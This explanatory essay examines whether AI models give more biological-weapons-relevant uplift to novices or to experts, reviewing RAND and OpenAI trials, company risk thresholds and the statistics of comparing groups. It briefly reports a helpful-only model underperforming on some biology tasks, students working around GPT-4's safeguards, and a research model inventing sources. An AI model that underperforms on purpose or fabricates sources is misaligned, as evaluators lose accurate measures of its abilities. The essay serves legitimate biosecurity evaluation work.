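# Whether AI Helps Biology Experts or Novices More, Across Generations of Models

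## How uplift is measured and compared between novices and experts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods, summarise research and help scientists plan experiments. Most of this help serves medicine and basic science, but some of it would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Since 2023, AI companies and research organisations have run trials to measure how much the models help people with biological tasks relevant to weapons.

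Trials have differed on whether novices or experts benefit more. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with students and PhD biologists and found small gains that were larger for the biologists. Later trials found large gains for beginners on written tasks but little gain in the laboratory. The results may differ partly because the models improved quickly over the period, and partly because researchers chose participants and scored their work in different ways.

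### Uplift, the control group and the unrestricted model

Uplift is how much better people do on a task with an AI model than similar people do without it. The control group, which works without the model, usually has the internet, because anyone planning an experiment would already have search engines and published papers, and the trial should measure only what the model adds to those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's pre-release tests, includes a small trial of this type. Seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet.

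Companies also use the word "uplift" for weaker evidence, such as people's own ratings of how much a model helped them in an exercise. Anthropic mentions an internet-only group for its chemists but none for the five three-person teams that worked through a biological scenario, and it reports the uplift those teams said they received. Such ratings can show which parts of a task the model helped with, but they are a poor guide to how much it helped, because participants cannot know what they would have produced without it.

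A model's score on a biology test measures the model's knowledge rather than uplift. To benefit from that knowledge, a person still has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and, in a laboratory, carry out the advice by hand. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes considerable scientific expertise and skill with language models, so a model with a high test score does not give everybody the same uplift.

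Trials also differ in which version of a model they use. Public versions refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so a trial with one measures the model's knowledge and its safeguards together. To separate the two, laboratories test a version without the refusals, which they often call "helpful-only". Anthropic used an early helpful-only version for the Mythos 5 uplift trials. Outside testers sometimes get access to such versions too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an unreleased variant of OpenAI's model that had no biological safeguards, alongside variants that did. However, Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version still considered refusing, or performed below its ability, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company did not think this changed its conclusions much.

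The version of a model used in a trial can determine whether novices or experts appear to gain more. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how the company trains its public models to handle biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The models are meant to give high-level insight that is useful to experts but withhold the detail a novice would need to do harm. If that training works, a trial of the public version should find a larger gain for experts, but this would reveal little about how much the underlying model could help either group.

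### Different meanings of "novice" and "expert"

Researchers have used "novice" and "expert" to describe very different people. OpenAI's 2024 study compared students with PhD biologists. A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026 tested novices in a real laboratory and had no expert group. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a planning exercise on a plant disease that compared PhD biologists who specialised in plant disease with PhD biologists who did not.

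| Study | Less experienced group | More experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial (2026) | People with little or no laboratory experience | None |
| OpenAI, study of GPT-4 (2024) | Students with at least one university course in biology | Biologists with PhDs, without expertise in weapons |
| Anthropic, planning exercise with Mythos 5 (2026) | Microbiologists with PhDs who do not specialise in plant disease | Specialists in plant disease, including two world-leading experts |

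A biologist with a PhD therefore counts as an expert in OpenAI's study but belongs to the less experienced group in Anthropic's exercise. The labels can shift even within one document. In the overview of its tests, Anthropic says the teams in the biological scenario include a "domain expert", but in the results section it calls the same teams "non-expert". It also describes the trial with PhD chemists as a non-expert exercise. Presumably the missing expertise is in weapons, but a reader who saw only the summary might think the participants had no scientific training.

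Labels for participants are clearer when they are based on what people have done. A novice has little or no experience of complex laboratory biology. A generalist biologist has a PhD in biology but does not specialise in the trial's problem, and a specialist does research in exactly that field. A finding that AI lets generalists match specialists is not direct evidence of what it does for novices, who may lack basic skills that both other groups have.

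### Three measures of uplift

Two studies that define novices the same way can still reach different conclusions about whether novices or experts gained more, because they measure the gain differently. In a hypothetical trial, novices and experts do the same task, their work is scored from 0 to 10, and a plan becomes dangerous at a score of 7.

| | Mean without AI | Mean with AI | Difference | Ratio | Mean reaches 7? |
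|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2 | 4 | 2 points | 2.0 | No |
| Experts | 5 | 8 | 3 points | 1.6 | Yes |

Experts gain more points, rising from 5 to 8 while novices rise from 2 to 4. Novices gain more in relative terms, because their score doubles while the experts' score increases by 60%. Only the experts pass the danger threshold. Two research teams could therefore accurately report opposite conclusions from the same data about which group AI helps more.

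None of the three measures is simply the right one. Ratios depend on where the scale starts. If the markers gave everyone four extra points for writing in complete sentences, novices would go from 6 to 8 and experts from 9 to 12, and both ratios would be 1.33. With five extra points, the experts' ratio would be higher. The difference in points would stay the same, but using it assumes that every point is equally hard to earn. Moving from 2 to 4 might mean adding steps that any textbook lists, while moving from 5 to 8 might mean finding an error that would have ruined the procedure.

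The third measure, the share of people who pass a threshold, is the closest to what governments and companies worry about. But it does not capture any progress below the threshold, and someone has to decide where to set it. An average score is not always a good basis for that decision, because a plan can score well on most of its steps and still contain a critical failure, an error that would by itself make the procedure fail.

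The share above the threshold also depends on how widely people vary around the mean. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, AI raises the proportion of experts above 7 from about 9% to 75%, and the proportion of novices from about 0.04% to 2.3%. The experts' gain is far larger in percentage points, but the novices' chance of passing grows more than fiftyfold and the experts' only about eightfold. Agreeing on a threshold therefore doesn't settle whether to compare differences or ratios.

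A test's difficulty can also favour one group. If experts already score 9 out of 10 without AI, they can gain at most one point, however good the model is. This ceiling effect makes novices look like the main beneficiaries. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that no novice finishes it with or without AI. The measured uplift is then zero, even if AI helped some novices complete most of the task. Ratios are unreliable near the floor because a rise from 0.5% to 2% is a fourfold gain, and a rise from zero has no defined ratio.

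Researchers can reduce both problems by scoring intermediate steps and choosing tasks that experts find hard. On one virology test that Anthropic uses, experts average only 0.221 out of 1, so they have plenty of room to improve. But novices may score so low on such a test that small differences between them can't be distinguished from the effects of guessing.

### Differential uplift and the number of participants

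Differential uplift is the uplift of one group compared with the uplift of another. Measured in points, it is a difference between two differences:

(experts with AI − experts without AI) − (novices with AI − novices without AI)

In the invented example, this is (8 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 1 point in favour of the experts. The ratio version divides the experts' uplift by the novices', which gives 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8. A value below 1 favours the novices.

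Differential uplift is much harder to detect than uplift. If a study has four groups of *n* people each (experts and novices, each with and without AI), and scores in every group have a standard deviation of σ, then each group's mean has a variance of σ²/*n*. Differential uplift is calculated by adding and subtracting all four means, and the variances of independent means add up even when the means are subtracted. The total variance is therefore 4σ²/*n*, and the standard error, its square root, is 2σ/√*n*.

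The pooled main effect is the average uplift across experts and novices together. It uses the same four means but divides the sum of the two uplifts by 2, so its variance is a quarter that of differential uplift, and its standard error is σ/√*n*, half that of differential uplift. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, a trial needs four times as many people to detect a differential uplift as to detect a pooled uplift of the same size.

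If σ is 2 points and each group has 25 people, about the size of the groups in OpenAI's 2024 study, the pooled uplift of 2.5 points in the example has a standard error of 0.4, a very clear result. The differential uplift of 1 point has a standard error of 0.8, so chance alone could easily produce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a pooled uplift of 1 point at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 125 people in all. Detecting a differential uplift of 1 point takes about 500, or four times as many. The difference between groups will often be smaller than the average gain, and if it is half as large, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the average gain.

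Experts are also scarce and expensive to recruit, and adding novices does little to make up for having few experts. A trial with 10 experts and 100 novices in each arm has 220 participants, but it measures differential uplift only about as precisely as a balanced trial with 73. Very small trials are unlikely to detect even a single group's uplift unless it is large. Anthropic's chemical trial had seven people using a model and three in the control group, so the true gain would have to be about two standard deviations for the trial to have a good chance of detecting it.

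A common mistake is to conclude that experts gained more than novices because the experts' gain was statistically significant and the novices' was not. With 25 people per group and the same spread as before, an expert gain of 1.3 points would be significant and a novice gain of 0.9 would not, but the difference between them is only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Comparing novices from one trial with experts from another is even riskier, because the task, the model and the marking usually differ too.

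### Who gains more and who first reaches a dangerous level

Even if a trial settled which group gains more, it would leave open which group first becomes able to do something dangerous. Discussions of AI and biology often merge these two questions. Suppose AI takes novices from 1 to 6 and experts from 6.5 to 7.5, with the threshold again at 7. The novices gain more in points and far more by ratio, but on average only the experts cross the threshold, because they started close to it.

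A company has to measure gains in performance to learn what a model adds, but when deciding whether to restrict the model, it needs to know what people can do with it and what they could have done without it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk are mostly about dangerous levels of ability, and they specify whose ability counts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the version that took effect in July 2026. The Mythos 5 system card labels them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The policy's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree,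 which is more training than some participants in novice trials have.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do the whole job without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, and there might be hundreds of these specialists. To judge what the team could do without the model, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An ordinary control group does not reproduce that baseline, because it uses the internet as it is on the day of the trial.

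CB-1 is therefore about whether people with modest training can reach a dangerous level, while CB-2 is about whether generalists can reach the level of specialists. A direct test of CB-2 would compare generalists who have AI with specialists who do not. In Anthropic's planning exercise, both kinds of team had Mythos 5. This made the comparison harder for the generalists, assuming the model did not make the specialists worse, but it means the exercise cannot show how much either kind of team gained. Anthropic also revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026, so judgments from before and after that date do not rest on quite the same test. In June, the company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged, with less confidence than for earlier models, that it fell short of CB-2.

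OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. For biology, OpenAI defined High in 2025 as the ability to give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. Across all kinds of risk, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. This is close to Anthropic's division between known and novel weapons. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development.

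These definitions may change soon. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework out of date for the systems it was building (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Both levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed separate biological evaluations for High and Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models were rated High for biology and chemistry.

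The definition of High mentions only novices, but OpenAI is also concerned about experts. When it first applied the rating to a product, ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it identified two routes to misuse, according to Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. The product could help beginners make or use dangerous biological materials, or make it easier for experts to create, modify and deploy known threats. Saving an expert months of work on a known threat would be a large gain, but the novice definition would not count it.

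The definition also doesn't say how many novices a model has to enable. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that High could refer to 0.01% of novices or to all of them, and Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is open to the same objection. The number of novices enabled can change which group looks more dangerous. In the invented bell-curve example, AI brings 2.3% of novices and 75% of experts above the threshold. If there were a hundred novices for every expert, about three times as many novices as experts would be above it.

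## 2023 to early 2024: the RAND and OpenAI studies

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled study of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. RAND, an American research organisation, studied small teams using models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI studied individuals using GPT-4. Both compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither reported a statistically significant benefit. Only OpenAI set out to compare experts with less experienced people. Its experts gained more, but they also had a different version of the model.

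### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), had researchers play attackers in teams of three. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. Each of the twelve teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member and no laboratory work.

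Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans independently, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and gave final scores. A plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalises plans that are good in only one respect. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, giving a viability of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

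Teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. Chance could easily explain the 0.22-point difference (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the models had no effect). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was significant. On biology alone, teams with a model averaged 3.38 and the others averaged 4.13, which was also not a significant difference. No plan scored near 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" range begins.

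Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. A gain of 0.8 would have been substantial, since the twelve teams' scores ranged only from 1.98 to 5.11. RAND estimated that the study could have detected a change of about 1 point, but this is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. RAND did acknowledge that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

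Refusals may also have hidden some of the models' capabilities. In the chat logs, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B was more willing to answer, but some of its users found that checking its answers cancelled out the time it saved. RAND did not test any models without safeguards. It also did not disclose the models' names. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that without the names, policymakers can't relate the results to particular models' characteristics. The lack of names also makes the study hard to place in a comparison across generations.

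The RAND study cannot show whether novices or experts benefit more, because RAND deliberately mixed skills within each of the twelve teams. It suggested that each team include a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. The teams still differed a great deal. One of the four teams with internet access but no model spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it had the lowest viability score of the four. Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's membership affected its score more than access to a model did.

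### RAND's teams without experience in biology

RAND added three teams with different backgrounds, all in the third scenario. Two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The other team was very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. The table gives the viability scores of every team in that scenario.

| Team | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
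|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills, including biology | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Little experience of biology or AI | No team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Skilled with AI, no biology | No team | No team | 5.24 |

The two inexperienced teams came last and third from last among all fifteen. (RAND published an overall score of 1.25 for the team with LLM B, but its component scores, 3.00 for biology and 1.25 for operations, would give 1.94, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The ranking is the same either way.) The scores do not measure how much the models helped novices, because RAND had no inexperienced team that worked without a model.

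RAND did compare the inexperienced teams with the internet-only team in the same scenario, and they scored 1.45 and 2.32 points lower. But that team had more experience, so the comparison combines two effects:

(novices with AI − experienced team without AI) = novice uplift − (experienced team without AI − novices without AI)

The last bracket is the gap in skill that would exist if nobody had AI, which RAND did not measure. If that gap was 2 points, LLM A raised its team's score by 0.55 points, but if it was 1 point, LLM A lowered the score by 0.45 points. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show how much worse the inexperienced teams might have done without a model.

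One matching control team would have helped but would not have been enough. The four standard teams with LLM A had similar backgrounds but scored from 2.37 to 5.11, although they worked on different scenarios. With that much variation, a difference between two single teams would be weak evidence about the model.

The team that was skilled with AI got the highest score in the study, 5.24. Walsh noted that this was almost double the average of the standard teams that had a model in the same scenario. RAND had added the team partway through, after seeing other teams struggle to get useful answers. RAND's review of the chat logs and its conversations with the team did not support the idea that skill with chatbots explained the high score. The team's biology score appeared to come mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature, and the team did not rely on the model for its central tactics.

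The score is also somewhat inflated. Only four specialists graded this plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. A similar reduction would bring the team down to about 4.7, still the best in its scenario but below the 5.11 that another team scored in a different scenario. Even so, a team with no background in biology read for several weeks and apparently produced a better plan than teams that included someone with biology experience. That is at least a reason not to treat formal training as a fixed limit on what people can write. But this team also had no control group, so its result cannot show how much the model contributed.

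### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a simpler study with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly split each group in half, so that 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone, whereas RAND's worked in teams.

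Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that also supplied two of RAND's eight graders, wrote five tasks. Each covered one stage of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI called ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks concerned different agents and processes so that nobody could combine the answers into a complete plan. Participants had up to five hours for all five tasks and typically took about three. They had much less time than RAND's teams, but their questions were narrower and had correct answers.

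OpenAI mainly graded answers on accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out. A virology expert graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. OpenAI also measured how innovative the answers were, how long they took and how difficult participants found the tasks.

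Experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did in both accuracy and completeness. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not save either group time or make the tasks seem easier, and scores for innovation were low throughout.

The completeness gains may partly reflect how language models write. OpenAI noted that models produce long answers with many relevant details, while people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. Someone who pasted a long answer from GPT-4 could therefore score higher than someone who knew just as much but wrote less.

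Accuracy has a different problem. Participants who missed a preliminary step received no credit for the later steps in that part of the task, because an early failure would have made them useless. Walsh objected that a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as a person who got everything wrong. The rule could also favour experts. Suppose GPT-4 gives four of the five steps in part of a task but leaves out the first, which any biologist would know. An expert adds the missing step and gets credit for all five, while a student copies the same answer and gets none. This may be fair given the purpose of the test, but it means that the score measures the ability to repair an answer as well as the information in it.

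The results also differed by task. On magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. The students' average gain was only 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points in total across all five, so the experts were probably not far ahead on these two tasks to begin with. OpenAI also found that detailed information about dangerous biology was easier to find online than it had expected, which would help explain why the model helped both groups so little.

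### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It ran a separate test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, or fifty tests in total. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

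To prevent such false positives, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With fifty tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. None of the differences met the corrected level, and a second kind of test, based on ranks instead of averages, gave the same result. However, OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple tests.

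Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, criticised this analysis in his newsletter in February 2024. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of combined accuracy. He wrote that OpenAI had probably inadvertently understated the risk by correcting for dozens of comparisons. He also objected to press reports that treated the result as reassuring, since a small study that finds no significant effect does not prove there is none.

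Marcus is right that a single test of a main outcome needs no correction, but the researchers have to choose that outcome before they see the data. OpenAI presented five measures side by side. Singling out total accuracy afterwards because that result was significant would have been the kind of selection the correction is designed to prevent. Marcus proposed a follow-up with a larger group of experts and a single test, which would avoid this problem because the test would be registered in advance.

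OpenAI's report also acknowledged that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in a safety test a false negative could be much worse. If GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, a single uncorrected test on 50 experts would detect the gain about two times in three. With a correction for fifty tests, it would do so less than a fifth of the time. A company that wants an early warning has good reason to avoid a test that would usually miss a gain of that size.

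Later accounts often omit these details. Walsh wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI said this only about total accuracy, in a footnote. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the finding as at most a mild, non-significant uplift. That accurately summarizes OpenAI's corrected tests, but a reader could take it to mean that the study found no sign of an effect.

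Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He counted the experts who scored at least 8 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for concern. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. Marcus compared this to getting five tails in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results are not independent the way coin flips are. If chance had put a few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have raised its results on several tasks.

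He also pointed out that on the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. This is a fourfold increase, but only five people reached the threshold. If the same five would have reached it with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. OpenAI's own tests of the threshold scores found no significant differences, though the combined effect across tasks was moderately large for experts.

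### The size of the expert advantage

Marcus also thought there was less reason to worry about non-experts, few of whom reached the threshold, than about experts, who seemed to get help at every stage. His criticism of the statistics does not establish this difference, because even a statistically significant gain for experts would not show that they gained more than non-experts.

The accuracy gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points differ by 0.63. Whether this difference is large depends on how much scores varied between people, which the main results in OpenAI's report do not include. With 25 people in each of the four groups and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 2 × 1.5 / √25 = 0.6, so the observed difference is about one standard error from zero. If GPT-4 helped experts and novices equally, a study of this size would produce a gap at least this large,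 in either direction, about 29% of the time.

OpenAI's significance tests provide a check on the assumed standard deviation of 1.5. The gain in total accuracy was significant before OpenAI corrected for multiple tests, but not after. If that result is for the experts, or for all participants together, and the correction covered about fifty tests, the standard deviation was probably between 0.9 and 1.9. The next table shows the expert advantage across most of that range. Positive numbers mean that experts gained more than students.

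| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of the 0.63-point gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | −0.5 to 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.76 | −0.9 to 2.1 |

In every row, the data are compatible with experts and students gaining equally, with students gaining slightly more, and with experts gaining more by much more than 0.63 points. The gap in completeness is only 0.41 points, so it is even less certain if completeness scores varied about as much as accuracy scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a study would need about 700 people, seven times as many as OpenAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gap of 0.63.

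OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended. Their median age was 25, and they probably did not represent undergraduates, let alone complete beginners. A study with less experienced students would have found a larger expert advantage if the benefit of GPT-4 rises steadily with training. But the data do not show that it does, and people who know very little might gain more than either group because they have the most to learn.

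### Different versions of GPT-4

The comparison has another flaw, which a larger study with the same design would not have fixed. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used a standard version with safeguards. OpenAI considered the research version too sensitive for the students and gave only the vetted experts access, at a secure site where staff watched them work and confiscated their phones.

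The 0.63-point gap therefore combines the effect of expertise with the effect of using a less restricted model. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to have GPT-4 or not, but every expert who had it got the research version and every student who had it got the standard one, so randomisation cannot separate the two effects. A larger sample would have measured the combined effect more precisely without showing how much of it came from expertise.

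OpenAI counted refusals in two ways. A text search found refusals in 30 student conversations, about 10% of the total, and in 3 expert conversations, about 1%. A classifier based on GPT-4 found a smaller difference between the groups, with refusals or errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. Both counts include some technical faults, such as lost connections, that looked like refusals in the records. Students also spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past the safeguards, according to OpenAI, so a refusal could delay them even if they eventually got an answer.

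A rough calculation suggests that these refusals alone did not create the gap. The 25 students with GPT-4 answered five tasks each, for a total of 125 answers. If each of the 30 refusals found by the text search affected a different answer, the largest number possible, and GPT-4 gave no help on those answers, then about a quarter of the answers had no benefit. Without refusals, the students' average gain would have been 0.33 points instead of 0.25. To account for the whole gap of 0.63, each refusal would have had to lower an answer's score by about 2.6 points on average. Individual refusals could have done that, since participants who missed an early step also lost credit for later ones, but an average effect that large seems unlikely.

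OpenAI compared a sample of conversations and noticed that the research version also differed from the standard version in ways unrelated to safety. It wrote longer lists, in one example with 18 items where the standard version gave 10. It also gave more statistics and was more willing to cite sources, some of which it invented. Longer lists would tend to raise scores for completeness, because graders gave credit for relevant details. The experts' larger gain in completeness could therefore have appeared even if both groups used their models equally well. The standard version may also have given cautious or vague answers that a search for refusals would miss.

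The experts asked more detailed questions, while the students seemed to send more messages and were much more familiar with chatbots. Some participants in both groups ignored GPT-4, since using it was optional. The measured gain is therefore a better guide to what people do when they have access to a model than to what they could achieve by using it well.

### OpenAI's second study, with GPT-4o

For a later study, reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI tested experts and novices on questions about the same five stages, again with help from Gryphon Scientific. This time it randomly assigned people in both groups to use the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. Comparing experts and novices who used the same version makes it possible to separate the effect of expertise from that of the safeguards.

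OpenAI published the results only as a chart of pass rates, without average gains for the two groups or a test of whether they differed. Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described some of the figures in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. By his reading, GPT-4o raised novices' pass rates from 20–30% with the internet to 50–70%, while experts with only the internet scored 30–50%. Novices with the model therefore did at least as well as experts without it. The novices' gain is much larger than the one for students in January. Righetti gave no figure for experts who used GPT-4o, so we can't tell from his account which group benefited more.

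The two studies also used different measures, a pass rate and an average score out of 10. When many people are just below the pass mark, a slight rise in the average score can come with a steep rise in the pass rate. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o's biological risk as Low, the bottom of its four levels at the time. Righetti found another discrepancy in the results OpenAI published the following month. GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on what seemed to be the same test, though novices using it had passed more than half the time. He suggested that having a person involved might matter a great deal, but also that OpenAI could have changed the questions or the scoring.

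## Three explanations of the early expert advantage

In OpenAI's study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but a study of that size could have produced the gap by chance. If the gap was not due to chance, there are three main explanations. The study's design may have created it, GPT-4 may have been too unreliable for people who couldn't judge its answers, or experts may have practical skills that written advice cannot replace. More than one of these could be true, but they lead to different predictions about later trials.

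### The design of the study

OpenAI gave the experts in its study a less restricted version of GPT-4 than it gave the students. If that difference caused the experts' advantage, the study provides no evidence about the effect of expertise.

There was also very little other evidence of an expert advantage. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues listed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Only OpenAI's could have shown that experts gained more than novices. In the earliest, from 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots, and there was no comparison group without them. RAND's study put people with different skills on the same teams. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say how many people took part or what training they had.

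If the design was responsible, the gap should vanish when experts and novices use the same unrestricted model, even a weak one. The best test would be to repeat the 2024 study with the unrestricted GPT-4 for everyone. OpenAI's later study of GPT-4o came close, but the company did not publish the average gain for each group. Trials with newer models are a less clean test because those models are also more reliable, which could itself close the gap. If experts still gain clearly more than novices with the same unrestricted model, unequal versions cannot be the whole explanation.

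### Unreliable models

Experts may benefit more from a weak model because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people without enough knowledge of a field cannot tell whether an AI model's instructions are accurate. Experts can interpret the instructions better, though they would still have to check them in the laboratory.

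A simple formula shows why this advantage should fade. Suppose a model gives correct advice on a step with probability *r*, and a user who receives wrong advice notices and corrects it with probability *c*. The user then completes the step with probability

*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

The gap between an expert and a novice is (1 − *r*) times the difference in their values of *c*. As *r* approaches 1, the gap shrinks to zero, however much better the expert is at catching errors.

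For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and novices catch a quarter of its errors while experts catch three quarters. Novices then complete the step with probability 0.7 and experts with probability 0.9. Now suppose a better model is right 96% of the time, but its remaining errors are subtle, and experts catch only half of them while novices still catch a quarter. The probabilities become 0.97 for novices and 0.98 for experts. The experts' ability to check the model's work still helps them, but less, because the model makes few errors.

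The formula leaves out skill at asking questions, which could make *r* higher for some users than for others. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI in education, uses the term "AI Interaction Competence" for the ability to state a goal, interpret the model's answers and refine them. It treats this ability as a main reason some people benefit more than others. Guidance and training reduced the variation between users without lowering their average performance, so novices might partly catch up even if the model stayed the same.

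General skill with chatbots probably does not explain OpenAI's result, however. The students were much more familiar with chatbots than the experts were, yet gained less. If the experts gained more by asking better questions, it was more likely because they knew what to ask about biology.

If this explanation is right, experts should gain more than novices from a weak model, even when both use the same unrestricted version. The gap should shrink as models make fewer mistakes and depend less on precise questions.

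### A chain of ten steps

The number of steps in a project also affects who gains more. The next table uses invented single-step probabilities for a project that succeeds only if all ten of its steps do. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is the chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

| | Novices, each step | Novices, all ten steps | Experts, each step | Experts, all ten steps |
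|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| With a weak model | 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| With a strong model | 0.97 | 0.737 | 0.98 | 0.817 |

The weak model raises the experts' overall chance by 0.24 and the novices' by only 0.03. But it multiplies the novices' chance by about 4,800, while the experts' chance roughly triples. With the strong model, novices gain slightly more even in absolute terms, 0.737 compared with 0.710.

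Experts benefit more from the weak model because help with one step does little for someone who will probably fail at another. If a model guaranteed success at one step and changed nothing else, an expert's overall chance of success would rise from 0.107 to 0.134. A novice's would rise from 0.000006 to 0.00002, a gain about 2,000 times smaller.

The reversal with the strong model depends on very small differences. Novices gain more than experts only if AI narrows the gap between the two groups, which is 0.107 without AI in this example. If the strong model raised novices to 0.96 at each step instead of 0.97, their overall chance would be 0.665, and experts would still gain more. The expert advantage in absolute terms could therefore last through several generations of models and then disappear suddenly.

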